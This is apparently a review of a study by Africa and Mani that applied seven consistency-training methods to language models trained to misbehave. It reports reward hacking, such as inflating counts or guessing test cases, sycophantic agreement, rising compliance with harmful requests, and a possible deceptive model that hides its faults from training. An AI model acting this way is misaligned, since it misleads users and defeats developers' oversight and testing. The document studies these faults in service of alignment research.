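- **Emergent misalignment:** behaving badly in general after training on risky financial advice.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.
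- **Spurious correlation:** treating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.

They then applied seven methods of consistency training:

| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | The most probable of three sampled responses, by average log-probability |
| Diverse-Decoding | The best of three responses generated in different ways, as chosen by a separate ranking model |
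| Multi-View Consistency | Responses whose meaning stays the same when the model reasons step by step or answers in a structured format |
| Self-Refinement | Its own revised draft |
| Self-Rewarding | Its own response, labelled with the score it gave itself |
| Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) | Its response to a neutral prompt, which it learns to repeat when the prompt contains a misleading cue |
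| Activation Consistency Training (ACT) | Its internal activations on a neutral prompt, which it learns to reproduce when the prompt contains a misleading cue |

For the first five methods, Africa and Mani used the misaligned model to generate responses to held-out prompts, trained it further on those responses, and compared its rate of misbehaviour before and after this training.

The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but its significance tests cover 682. The difference seems to arise because the total includes 80 runs for BCT and ACT combined, while the tests include 80 for each.

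### Less reward hacking, more sycophancy

The results depended on the fault. This table gives average changes in percentage points, and a negative number means less misbehaviour. The averages for the five response-based methods exclude the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | Change, five response-based methods | Change, BCT | Change, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
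| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −27.7 to −1.5 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | −5.3 to +0.2 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | −3.9 to +2.5 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | −1.7 to +7.8 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

After consistency training, reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually fell, while sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs. If the training had no systematic effect, each rate should fall in about half of the runs, and all three results are too far from half to be likely due to chance. However, many runs share a starting model, so they are not fully independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than the statistical tests imply.

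Results for individual methods are less certain. Only six of the 28 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. BCT and ACT reduced both reward hacking and emergent misalignment, while Self-Confidence and ACT increased sycophancy.

Some percentages in the paper's main chart differ from those in its text. For example, the chart shows Diverse-Decoding reducing reward hacking in 80% of runs, while the text gives 74%. The 80% figure is consistent with 20 of 25 runs on the smaller models, and the 74% figure with 20 of 27 runs once the two on 70-billion-parameter models are included. The percentages here come from the tests reported in the text.

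The large falls under BCT and ACT may partly reflect weaker ability, not only better conduct. Models trained with these methods averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The other five methods averaged about 52%, although a separate table of scores by model gives much lower figures. A model that can barely answer exam questions may also be unable to exploit a flaw in a scoring system.

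Reducing one fault didn't make the models safer overall either. On StrongREJECT, where a higher score means more compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. One passage in the appendix nevertheless treats the rise as an improvement.

### Does choosing the best sample explain it?

Several of the methods generate a few candidate responses and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this makes misbehaviour more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to be misaligned, and less common if they are less likely to be. In both cases, the effect grows with the number of candidates.

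Suppose half of a model's responses get a high score. If 60% of the high-scoring responses and 20% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned, a single random response is misaligned 40% of the time. With three candidates, there is a 7/8 chance that at least one has a high score, so the selected response is misaligned

7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 20% = 55%

of the time. If the two rates were the other way round, selection would cut the figure from 40% to 25%. If both were 40%, selection would make no difference.

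The measured scores were close to that last case. In most combinations that Africa and Mani examined, the misalignment rate varied by less than ten percentage points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. For Diverse-Decoding on reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter Instruct model, it ranged from 47% to 56%.

They found one clear exception, reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the highest-scoring responses were misaligned less often than the lowest-scoring ones. According to the proposition, selection should then reduce reward hacking. The appendix instead describes this pattern as consistent with an increase, which seems to be a mistake.

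Africa and Mani also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 in tests of reward hacking. A single candidate, which involves no selection, worked best or nearly best for all three methods. They conclude that the changes come mainly from a shift in the training data, rather than from selection: the responses used for training differ as a whole from what the model would normally write.

### Training on the model's own first choice

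A simple control supports part of this explanation. In greedy self-training, the model generates text by taking its most likely token at each step, then trains on that text without scoring or comparing candidates. Africa and Mani ran this 20 times for each fault. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs, by an average of 7.1 points, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, though by only 0.8 points on average.

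Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points on average, but it rose by 4 to 8 points under four of the five response-based methods. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection contribute to the rise. Their conclusion is compatible with the nearly flat scores, because a small difference in misalignment between high-scoring and low-scoring responses could matter for a change of a few points, but not for a fall of 28.

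Greedy self-training is an imperfect control, however, because it always takes the most likely token, while most of the other methods sample at random. In direct comparisons on the same models, only Multi-View Consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than greedy self-training did. Self-Refinement also starts from a greedy draft, yet it raised sycophancy by 7.8 points, which suggests that random sampling is not the whole explanation.

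The problem also occurs when a separate reward model, rather than the model itself, chooses the responses. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 such runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points.

The shift in the training data is only a partial explanation. If a model trained on unfiltered samples of its normal output, the distribution of responses to each prompt would not shift, so this explanation would predict little change. Greedy self-training does shift the distribution, towards the responses the model already favours. Africa and Mani acknowledge that a full causal explanation is still missing.

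### Brittle and stable faults

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. Reward hacks varied widely. Some repeated the same question to inflate a count, and others tried to guess the test cases. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. When models of 8 and 70 billion parameters responded to the same prompts, the KL divergence between their responses was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

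That comparison is indirect, because it measures whether two models resemble each other, not whether one model behaves the same way from run to run. There are also few ways to write a sycophantic reply to a question about common divisors. A stronger test would measure the variance of each misaligned model before training, then check whether it predicts the effect.

The results also varied with model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may carry out reward hacks more coherently, which would make reward hacking a stable fault as well. That explanation is a hypothesis, since there were only ten runs for each fault and one random seed. Still, the results mean that a developer can't assume a method that reduced reward hacking in a small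 model will do the same in a large one.

### Why earlier work found less sycophancy

Earlier researchers reported that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain the difference by the models' starting behaviour. The earlier models were ordinary assistants that usually answered well when the prompt contained no misleading cue. Training them to answer the same way when the cue was present spread that good behaviour to more prompts. The models in the newer study were already sycophantic, so the behaviour they copied was often bad.

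Suppose a model answers well on 95% of neutral prompts and 60% of prompts with a misleading cue. Training it to respond to cued prompts as it does to neutral ones should raise the 60% towards 95%. If another model answers well on only 10% of neutral prompts and 20% of cued prompts, the same training should lower the 20% towards 10%. That model would become as consistent as the first, but its answers to cued prompts would get worse.

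This explanation is plausible in general, but it fits the sycophancy test less well. In Africa and Mani's example, the neutral prompt is a request for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with no proposed answer for a sycophantic model to agree with. The model could still have copied a wrong answer or a habit of praise, or the training could have damaged its ability to do the calculation.

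Their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version is clearer evidence that the starting point matters. Averaged over the five response-based methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the model built from the base version but lowered it by 0.2 points in the one built from the instruction-tuned version. Earlier post-training therefore seems to have prevented the increase, even though Africa and Mani had trained both versions to be sycophantic. It made little difference to reward hacking, which fell by 16.0 and 14.9 points.

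Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and testing for misbehaviour again after it. They did not test deception, which they expect to be a coherent fault directed at a goal. If they are right, consistency training might strengthen it. A deceptive model could also give good answers to every training prompt, so the developer would see no sign of the behaviour that needed correcting.
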